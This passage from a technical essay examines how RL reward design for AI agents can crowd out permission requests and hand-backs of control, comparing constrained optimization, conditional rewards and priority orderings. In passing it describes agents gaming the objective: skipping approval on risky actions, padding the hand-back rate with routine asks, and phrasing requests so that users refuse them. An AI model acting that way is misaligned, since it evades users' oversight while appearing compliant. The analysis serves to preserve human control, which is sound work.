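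A developer could catch this mistake by logging each reward's influence, which is its weight times its spread within groups. Suppose half the attempts succeed and a fifth hand back. When the algorithm adds the rewards before normalizing them, hand-backs account for 19% of the total influence at a completion reward of 1, and 11%, 6% and 3% at the higher levels. Under GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately, the share stays at 23% at every level, so the developer has to apply the multiplier after normalization to change the balance. The experiment should also leave out any cap on the total reward, like the one Sun and colleagues used, because it can cancel part of the change.

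### Why two settings and one seed are not enough

Raising a weight may increase a behaviour up to a point and then reduce it. In *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) trained a hybrid vehicle controller to finish each trip with the battery charge in a narrow range. They penalized trips that ended outside the range and varied the upper limit on the penalty weight. The controller met the requirement on 39.8% of trips with a limit of 100, 79.7% with 350 and 49.2% with 1,000. They attribute the decline at 1,000 to noisier updates that made training unstable.

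Results were much better with a penalty of 350 than with 100, but worse with 1,000 than with 350, so the apparent effect of a larger penalty depends on which values are compared. Someone who tried only 100 and 1,000 would see a modest gain and miss the better result at 350. The task is far from language models, and the weight enforced a requirement instead of rewarding completion, but multiplying a completion reward by 8 could make training unstable in the same way.

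All the runs in that comparison used the same random seed. When Rownak and colleagues repeated the best setting with four seeds, the results ranged from 66.9% to 84.0%. The peak stands out from this variation, but the gap of about nine points between the lowest and highest settings does not. If hand-back rates varied as much between seeds, the difference between two single runs would have to be about 22 points to exceed twice its standard error. With four seeds at each setting, about 11 points would be enough.

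Raising the multiplier on the completion reward can't lower the best policy's completion return, as proved earlier. So if the agent completes clearly fewer tasks at a completion reward of 8 than at 4, training hasn't found the best policy, and a fall in hand-backs between those two settings isn't good evidence of crowding out.

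## Choosing a training method that keeps hand-backs as completion pay grows

If tests show that the completion reward is crowding out hand-backs, increasing $w$ can correct this, but the problem returns when the completion reward or the model's skill grows. Other methods set something other than a weight in advance, such as the hand-back rate, the conditions under which completion earns a reward, or the priority between the two objectives.

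### Setting a required rate instead of a weight

In constrained reinforcement learning, the developer sets the rate the agent must reach, and the training algorithm looks for the weight. Let $C(\pi)$ be the expected completion return of policy $\pi$, $h(\pi)$ its hand-back rate in cases that require one, and $d$ the required rate. The problem is

$$\max_\pi C(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(\pi) \ge d$$

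The usual approach turns the requirement into an extra term with a weight $\lambda \ge 0$, called the multiplier. The result is the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = C(\pi) + \lambda\,[h(\pi) - d]$$

For a given $\lambda$, the best policy is the one with the highest $C + \lambda h$, because $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy. This is the familiar weighted sum with $w = \lambda$. The difference is that training also updates the multiplier, with a step size $\eta$:

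$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,[d - h(\pi)]\right)$$

The multiplier rises when the agent hands back too rarely and falls when it hands back more often than required.

Suppose a hand-back gives up 0.2 of expected completion reward, the reference model hands back 30% of the time, and the KL penalty has a strength of 0.1. The developer requires a rate of 80%. According to the KL formula given earlier, a multiplier of 0.42 produces that rate. The developer then doubles the completion reward, so each hand-back gives up 0.4. With a step size of 0.2, and assuming the policy settles after each update, training proceeds as follows:

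| Stage | Multiplier | Hand-back rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before doubling | 0.42 | 80% |
| Just after doubling | 0.42 | 35% |
| After 1 update | 0.51 | 57% |
| After 2 updates | 0.56 | 68% |
| After 3 updates | 0.58 | 73% |
| After 5 updates | 0.61 | 77% |
| Eventually | 0.62 | 80% |

A fixed weight of 0.42 would have left the rate at 35%. The multiplier ends up 0.2 higher, which matches the increase in the reward lost by handing back. The algorithm measures only the rate, so it didn't require the size of that increase as an input. It would respond the same way if the agent's growing skill had caused the increase.

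If the step size were 2 instead of 0.2, the multiplier would overshoot, and the rate would keep swinging between roughly 50% and almost 100%.

### How Constrained GRPO performed

Girgis and colleagues combined this approach with GRPO and tested it in a gridworld, in simulated driving and on mathematics problems. Each test set a required rate for one behaviour while another reward worked against meeting it, but none involved hand-backs.

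Constrained GRPO normalizes each reward separately before applying the multipliers. This would cancel out a doubling of the completion reward, so the multiplier would only have to correct for changes in skill and behaviour. The multipliers and the weight on the main reward add up to 1, so a badly missed requirement can account for most of the update.

In the gridworld, the agent could step on lava at a rate of at most 1%, and the same limit applied to running low on battery. When the algorithm normalized the rewards separately, violations rose towards the limit as the agent used this allowance to reach its goal. When the algorithm added the rewards before normalizing, both violation rates dropped to nearly zero early in training and stayed there, and results varied more across the five random seeds. For hand-backs, the equivalent would be an agent that asks far more often than the developer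 requires.

The driving experiment is closer to the problem of crowding out. A model with 3 billion parameters planned four-second trajectories. The main reward covered progress, comfort and similar qualities, and the developer required the model to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each 99% of the time. Results on real test scenes were:

| Training | Stayed in drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
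|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Equal fixed weights, added first | 62.5% | 0.968 | 0.445 |
| Equal fixed weights, normalized separately | 66.1% | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Tuned fixed weights, normalized separately | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Required rates, added first | 88.7% | 0.868 | 0.743 |
| Required rates, normalized separately | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 |

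With fixed weights, the model made more progress but left the drivable area more often than before training, even when Girgis and colleagues gave the drivable area a weight of 0.8 and the main reward only 0.05. With required rates, the model stayed in the drivable area more often. Separate normalization helped further but reduced progress.

The multiplier could not always enforce its requirement. When the algorithm added the rewards before normalizing them, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum of 1, yet the drivable-area rate stayed below 99% throughout training and progress kept increasing. When the algorithm normalized each reward separately, the model responded within about 1,000 steps. Later in that run, collisions became more common, and the algorithm moved weight from the drivable area to collisions. A version based on PPO, an older algorithm that also trains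 a model to predict rewards, scored 0.737 with the same requirements, so much of the benefit comes from the required rates rather than from GRPO.

In the mathematics experiment, short answers were the main reward and correctness was a requirement, set at 95% of problems for the 7-billion-parameter model. That model answered 88.7% of test problems correctly, against 76.8% under GDPO, though its answers were about twice as long (257 tokens against 127). The smaller models also answered more problems correctly than under GDPO, by 3 points at 3 billion parameters and 8 points at 1.5 billion. There is only one GDPO result for each model size, so it's unclear whether a lower fixed weight on length would have kept correctness as high.

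All three models met their requirements on the training problems but missed the correctness requirement on the test problems. Similarly, an agent that meets an 80% hand-back requirement in training may fall below that rate with real users. The developer should measure the hand-back rate on new cases and set the requirement somewhat higher than the rate they need.

### When a fixed weight could have done the same

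Setting a required hand-back rate doesn't allow trade-offs that no weighted sum can reach. For any multiplier, the maximum of the Lagrangian is at least the best completion return among policies that meet the requirement, because the extra term is zero or positive for those policies. Each multiplier therefore gives an upper bound on that return. Strong duality means that the lowest of these bounds equals it.

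Policies A and C from earlier have returns of (0.9, 0) and (0.4, 1.0). With a required hand-back rate of 0.4, the Lagrangian is $0.9 - 0.4\lambda$ for A and $0.4 + 0.6\lambda$ for C. The larger of the two is lowest at $\lambda = 0.5$, where both equal 0.7. Following A in 60% of episodes and C in the rest also gives a completion return of 0.7, and it meets the requirement exactly. If the agent could only choose A, B or C without mixing them, the best policy meeting the requirement would be B, with a return of 0.6, leaving a gap of 0.1 that no multiplier could close.

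Paternain and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that there is no duality gap for a general class of randomized policies. They conclude that required rates and hand-picked weights trace the same Pareto front, and that learning the multiplier saves the developer an exhaustive search over weights. In the doubling example, the right weight was 0.42 before the change and 0.62 after. A developer who knew both numbers and switched at the right time wouldn't have needed a learned multiplier.

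The result requires that some policy exceed every requirement by a margin, a standard condition that *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) also relies on. The proof by Paternain and colleagues holds only approximately for models that can't represent every policy, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find the solution. Strong duality can also fail when the policy must meet its requirement in the worst of several possible environments, as *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows with a worked example. This may apply to a developer who wants an 80% hand-back rate whether users refuse 5% or 20% of requests.

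### When the multiplier doesn't settle

Even when the right multiplier exists, using it may not produce the right policy. Just below the tie at $\lambda = 0.5$, the best policy is A, which never hands back, so each update raises the multiplier by $0.4\eta$. Just above the tie, the best policy is C, which always hands back, so each update lowers the multiplier by $0.6\eta$. Training therefore makes about three updates under A for every two under C.

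The average over those updates meets the 40% requirement, but no single saved version of the model does. A developer who deploys the last version gets an agent that either always hands back control or never does. To get 40%, they would have to pick one of the two versions at random for each task or train a policy that randomizes.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a case where no weighting of the rewards produces the desired policy, despite strong duality. Its solution is to give the agent the multiplier as an input. The multiplier keeps changing while the agent works, and the agent learns to switch behaviour in response. Applied to hand-backs, this method would meet the required rate over many tasks, but an individual task might still contain none.

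A KL penalty is a simpler solution for language models. It breaks the tie between A and C, so the multiplier can settle at the weight of about 0.544 calculated earlier.

If the multiplier is an input, a developer could also adjust it after training. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues did something similar for teams of up to 10 simulated agents by keeping separate estimates of each action's value for the task and for the requirement. In their illustration, one action is worth 10 for the task and −5 for the requirement, while the other is worth 9 and −1. Raising the multiplier above 0.25 makes the second action the better choice without retraining. A model trained with GRPO has no such estimates to combine, so it would need the multiplier as an input.

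None of this guarantees a hand-back in every task that needs one. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method that tracks how much of its allowance the agent has used and sets the reward to minus infinity once the agent exceeds it. GRPO can't average an infinite penalty, and a very large one would make the other reward differences negligible. If one of eight attempts loses 100 points, the difference between finishing and failing the task changes an attempt's advantage by only about 0.03.

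### How an agent can meet the rate and still fail the user

Suppose 30% of an agent's decisions are risky and the rest are routine, and the developer requires hand-backs at 30% of all decisions. In the permission example from earlier, the agent gives up 0.3 of completion reward when it asks about a risky action and 0.02 when it asks about a routine one. It loses the least reward by asking about roughly 43% of the routine actions and none of the risky ones, which meets the requirement but leaves the user out of the decisions that matter.

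The multiplier settles near 0.02, but it must be at least 0.3 for the agent to ask about risky actions. The developer should therefore apply the requirement only to cases labelled as needing a hand-back and add a second requirement that limits unnecessary hand-backs.

But two requirements can conflict. Suppose the agent recognizes 85% of the cases that need a hand-back, and the rest look exactly like routine ones. If it may hand back in at most 5% of routine cases, it can hand back in at most about 86% of the cases that need it, so a requirement of 95% would be infeasible. Both multipliers would keep rising, and the completion reward would count for less and less. Girgis and colleagues warn that one infeasible requirement can stall progress on the others, so they chose lower correctness thresholds for their smaller models.

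The multiplier can also rise because the sampled attempts contain no hand-backs for it to reinforce. The developer can tell the two situations apart by checking how many groups contain a hand-back. If almost none do, training on examples of good hand-backs is likely to help more than lowering the requirement.

### Rewarding completion only after a required hand-back

The developer can also make the completion reward depend on the hand-back. In a case that requires approval, the agent receives $R$ for finishing the task only if it asked first and the user approved, no matter how good the result is. In all other cases, the completion reward works as usual.

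For the risky actions above, the agent succeeds 90% of the time without asking and 60% with asking. Asking therefore lowers the expected completion reward by $0.3R$ under ordinary scoring but raises it by $0.6R$ under the conditional rule. Doubling $R$ doubles both amounts, so a larger completion reward strengthens the incentive to hand back only under the conditional rule.

The method needs reliable labels, and the two kinds of labelling error affect it very differently. Suppose the scorer misses a share $m$ of the cases that need approval, and the agent can't predict which ones. In these cases, carrying on earns an average reward of $0.9mR$, while asking earns $0.6R$, so asking is better as long as the scorer misses fewer than two-thirds of them.

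False alarms do damage at a much lower rate. For routine actions, the agent succeeds 90% of the time without asking and 88% with asking. If the scorer wrongly demands approval in a share $f$ of these cases, carrying on is worth $0.9(1-f)R$ and asking is worth $0.88R$, so always asking pays more once $f$ exceeds about 2%. Doubling $R$ doesn't change that threshold, but it doubles the incentive to ask needlessly when $f$ is above it. This problem would show up as a rising hand-back rate in cases that don't require one.

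A penalty for unnecessary hand-backs can offset the false alarms, but it has to grow with the completion reward $R$. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the penalty on each hand-back labelled unnecessary would have to exceed about $0.08R$.

The developer also has to decide what the agent earns when a user refuses its request. If users refuse almost every request of some kind, the agent earns hardly more by asking than by carrying on, so training barely reinforces asking. Rewarding the agent for stopping when refused would fix that. But if this reward were the full $R$, the agent would earn more from a refusal than from an approval, which yields only $0.9R$ on average because the agent still fails 10% of the time. It could then learn to word its requests so that users say no. A reward of less than $0.9R$ avoids this.

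The conditional rule gives no training signal when every attempt in a group skips the hand-back, because they all get zero reward. If the model hands back control in 2% of attempts and succeeds in 60% of those, only about 9% of groups of eight attempts would contain one with a nonzero reward.

No published experiment appears to have tested this rule on hand-backs. The closest evidence is the driving experiment, in which Girgis and colleagues also trained a model whose whole score dropped to zero after any violation. Its overall score fell from 0.651 before training to 0.612, and the share of scenes without an at-fault collision fell from 95.3% to 89.7%. They think this happened because the learning signal vanished whenever the model broke a single rule. That score depended on four conditions, so a single hand-back condition would probably lose the signal less often. The GDPO experiments used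 a condition in the other direction, rewarding short answers only when they were correct, and this made the weights more predictable.

### Scoring the larger shortfall

The Chebyshev function from the earlier tests selects a compromise directly. For each objective, it subtracts the policy's return from the best return any policy can achieve and multiplies the difference by a weight. Training minimizes the largest of these weighted shortfalls. Qiu and colleagues show that, with suitable weights, this method can select each Pareto-optimal outcome individually, including those that tie under a weighted sum.

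If an agent follows C in a share $x$ of episodes and A in the rest, its completion shortfall is $0.5x$ and its hand-back shortfall is $1 - x$. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the larger weighted shortfall is smallest when the two are equal:

$$0.75 \times 0.5x = 0.25\,(1 - x)$$

The solution is $x = 0.4$, so these weights select the 40% hand-back rate that no weight in a plain sum could single out.

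Doubling the completion reward doubles the completion shortfall to $x$, and the solution drops to 0.25. Chebyshev scoring therefore replaces the jump from C to A with a gradual decline, but it doesn't hold the rate constant by itself. To keep it constant, the developer has to divide each shortfall by that objective's range of returns and remeasure that range whenever the rewards change.

Training with this method is also harder. With a weighted sum, scoring the average return gives the same result as averaging the scores of individual attempts. Dornheim (2022) points out in *gTLO* that this isn't true of nonlinear scores in general. Suppose a developer applies the weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to each attempt separately, with yes/no rewards. Every failed attempt has a largest weighted shortfall of 0.75 whether or not the agent hands back, so handing back doesn't improve the score on tasks that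 the agent can't complete.

Qiu and colleagues avoid this by working with expected returns. Their algorithm trains the main policy on a weighted sum and keeps moving weight towards the objective with the larger shortfall. It also trains one extra policy per objective to estimate the best achievable return. With completion and hand-backs as the objectives, that makes three policies, and training two additional language models would be expensive.

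In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to allocate a city's resources using a smoothed version of the Chebyshev function. They report that it works better than weighted sums on fronts that curve inward, but still performs poorly when those fronts also have breaks. Agents had particular trouble with objectives that gave no reward below a minimum level, and often spent resources without reaching it. An agent rewarded only if it hands back control at 40% or more of suitable moments could likewise interrupt the user several times and earn nothing for it.

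### Giving hand-backs strict priority

Thresholded ordering ranks the objectives instead of weighing them. The agent estimates each action's expected return for each objective and caps the estimate for the first objective at a threshold. It chooses the action with the highest capped value and uses the second objective only to break ties. With hand-backs first and a threshold of 0.7, a decision might look like this:

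| Action | Expected share of required hand-backs | Capped at 0.7 | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Ask now | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Check a file, then ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Carrying on loses at the first stage. The other two actions tie on hand-backs, so the agent checks the file first because that earns the higher completion reward. Multiplying the completion reward by 2 or by 100 doesn't change this choice, since that reward only breaks ties.

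Dornheim trained one network to follow this rule for many thresholds at once. In an image-based version of Deep Sea Treasure, the network found 98% of the Pareto-optimal solutions on average over ten runs, while weighted sums found only the two extremes, as in the earlier tests. The shared network first found the complete Pareto front after 61,000 steps on average, compared with about 142,000 for separate networks. In a simulated metal-forming process, the weighted sum again missed the middle of the front.

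These agents choose actions from estimated values, which GRPO doesn't produce. The method also requires tasks of limited length and allows rewards for the objective with the threshold only at the last step, so a developer would have to record hand-backs during the task and reward them at the end. A rough equivalent in GRPO would rank the attempts in each group, first by whether they made the required hand-backs and then by completion, and compute advantages from the ranks.

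Strict priority can give up a lot of task completion for a tiny gain in estimated hand-back value. An action with an estimated hand-back value of 0.69 loses to one at 0.70, even if the second lowers the chance of success from 90% to 10%. Small errors in the estimates can therefore have large effects. If completion collapses while the hand-back rate stays close to the threshold, the developer has probably set the threshold too high or applied it to the wrong objective.

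### Rescaling and adapting the weights

Decoupled normalization keeps the size of the completion reward from changing the balance, but task completion can still crowd out hand-backs as the model becomes more skilled. The adaptive methods tested in multi-reward experiments respond to gradients, spread or progress, and none compares the hand-back rate with a target.

One method sets each weight in proportion to the reward's standard deviation divided by its mean. For a yes/no hand-back reward, that ratio is 1 when the agent hands back control 50% of the time and 7 when it does so 2% of the time. The extra weight could help an agent recover a behaviour it has almost lost, but the weight would rise just as much if hand-backs had become rare because the agent no longer needed them. The method also reduces the weight as hand-backs become common, even if the developer wants them in every risky case.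 The final hand-back rate depends on the formula and the tasks.

These methods are most useful where asking already helps the agent complete the task but an unbalanced or noisy signal hides the benefit. For permission requests, they are better as a supplement to another method. The hand-back share of the update can stay steady while the agent hands control back less often, so a steady share doesn't show that the behavior has been preserved.

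### Matching the method to the case

For permission requests with clear rules, such as payments above a set amount, the conditional completion reward is the best starting point. A larger completion reward then gives the model more reason to ask, and clear rules produce few false alarms. If the labels are less certain, a required rate on a carefully checked sample is safer. A developer can also combine the two by making the completion reward conditional and using a multiplier to limit unnecessary requests.

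| Situation | Method | What stays fixed as the completion reward grows | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rules for when approval is necessary | Conditional completion reward | No reward for skipping a required hand-back | More hand-backs in routine cases |
| A target rate and a checked sample of cases | Required rate with a multiplier | The hand-back rate, if feasible | Multiplier close to zero or rising without end |
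| Hand-backs matter more than any gain in completion | Thresholded ordering | The priority of hand-backs | Completion collapses near the threshold |
| A compromise between two measured extremes | Chebyshev scoring with rescaled shortfalls | The position between the extremes | Rate drifts after a change in rewards |
| Asking helps completion, but the signal is unbalanced | Separate normalization or adaptive weights | The influence of each reward, at best | Steady influence but a falling rate |
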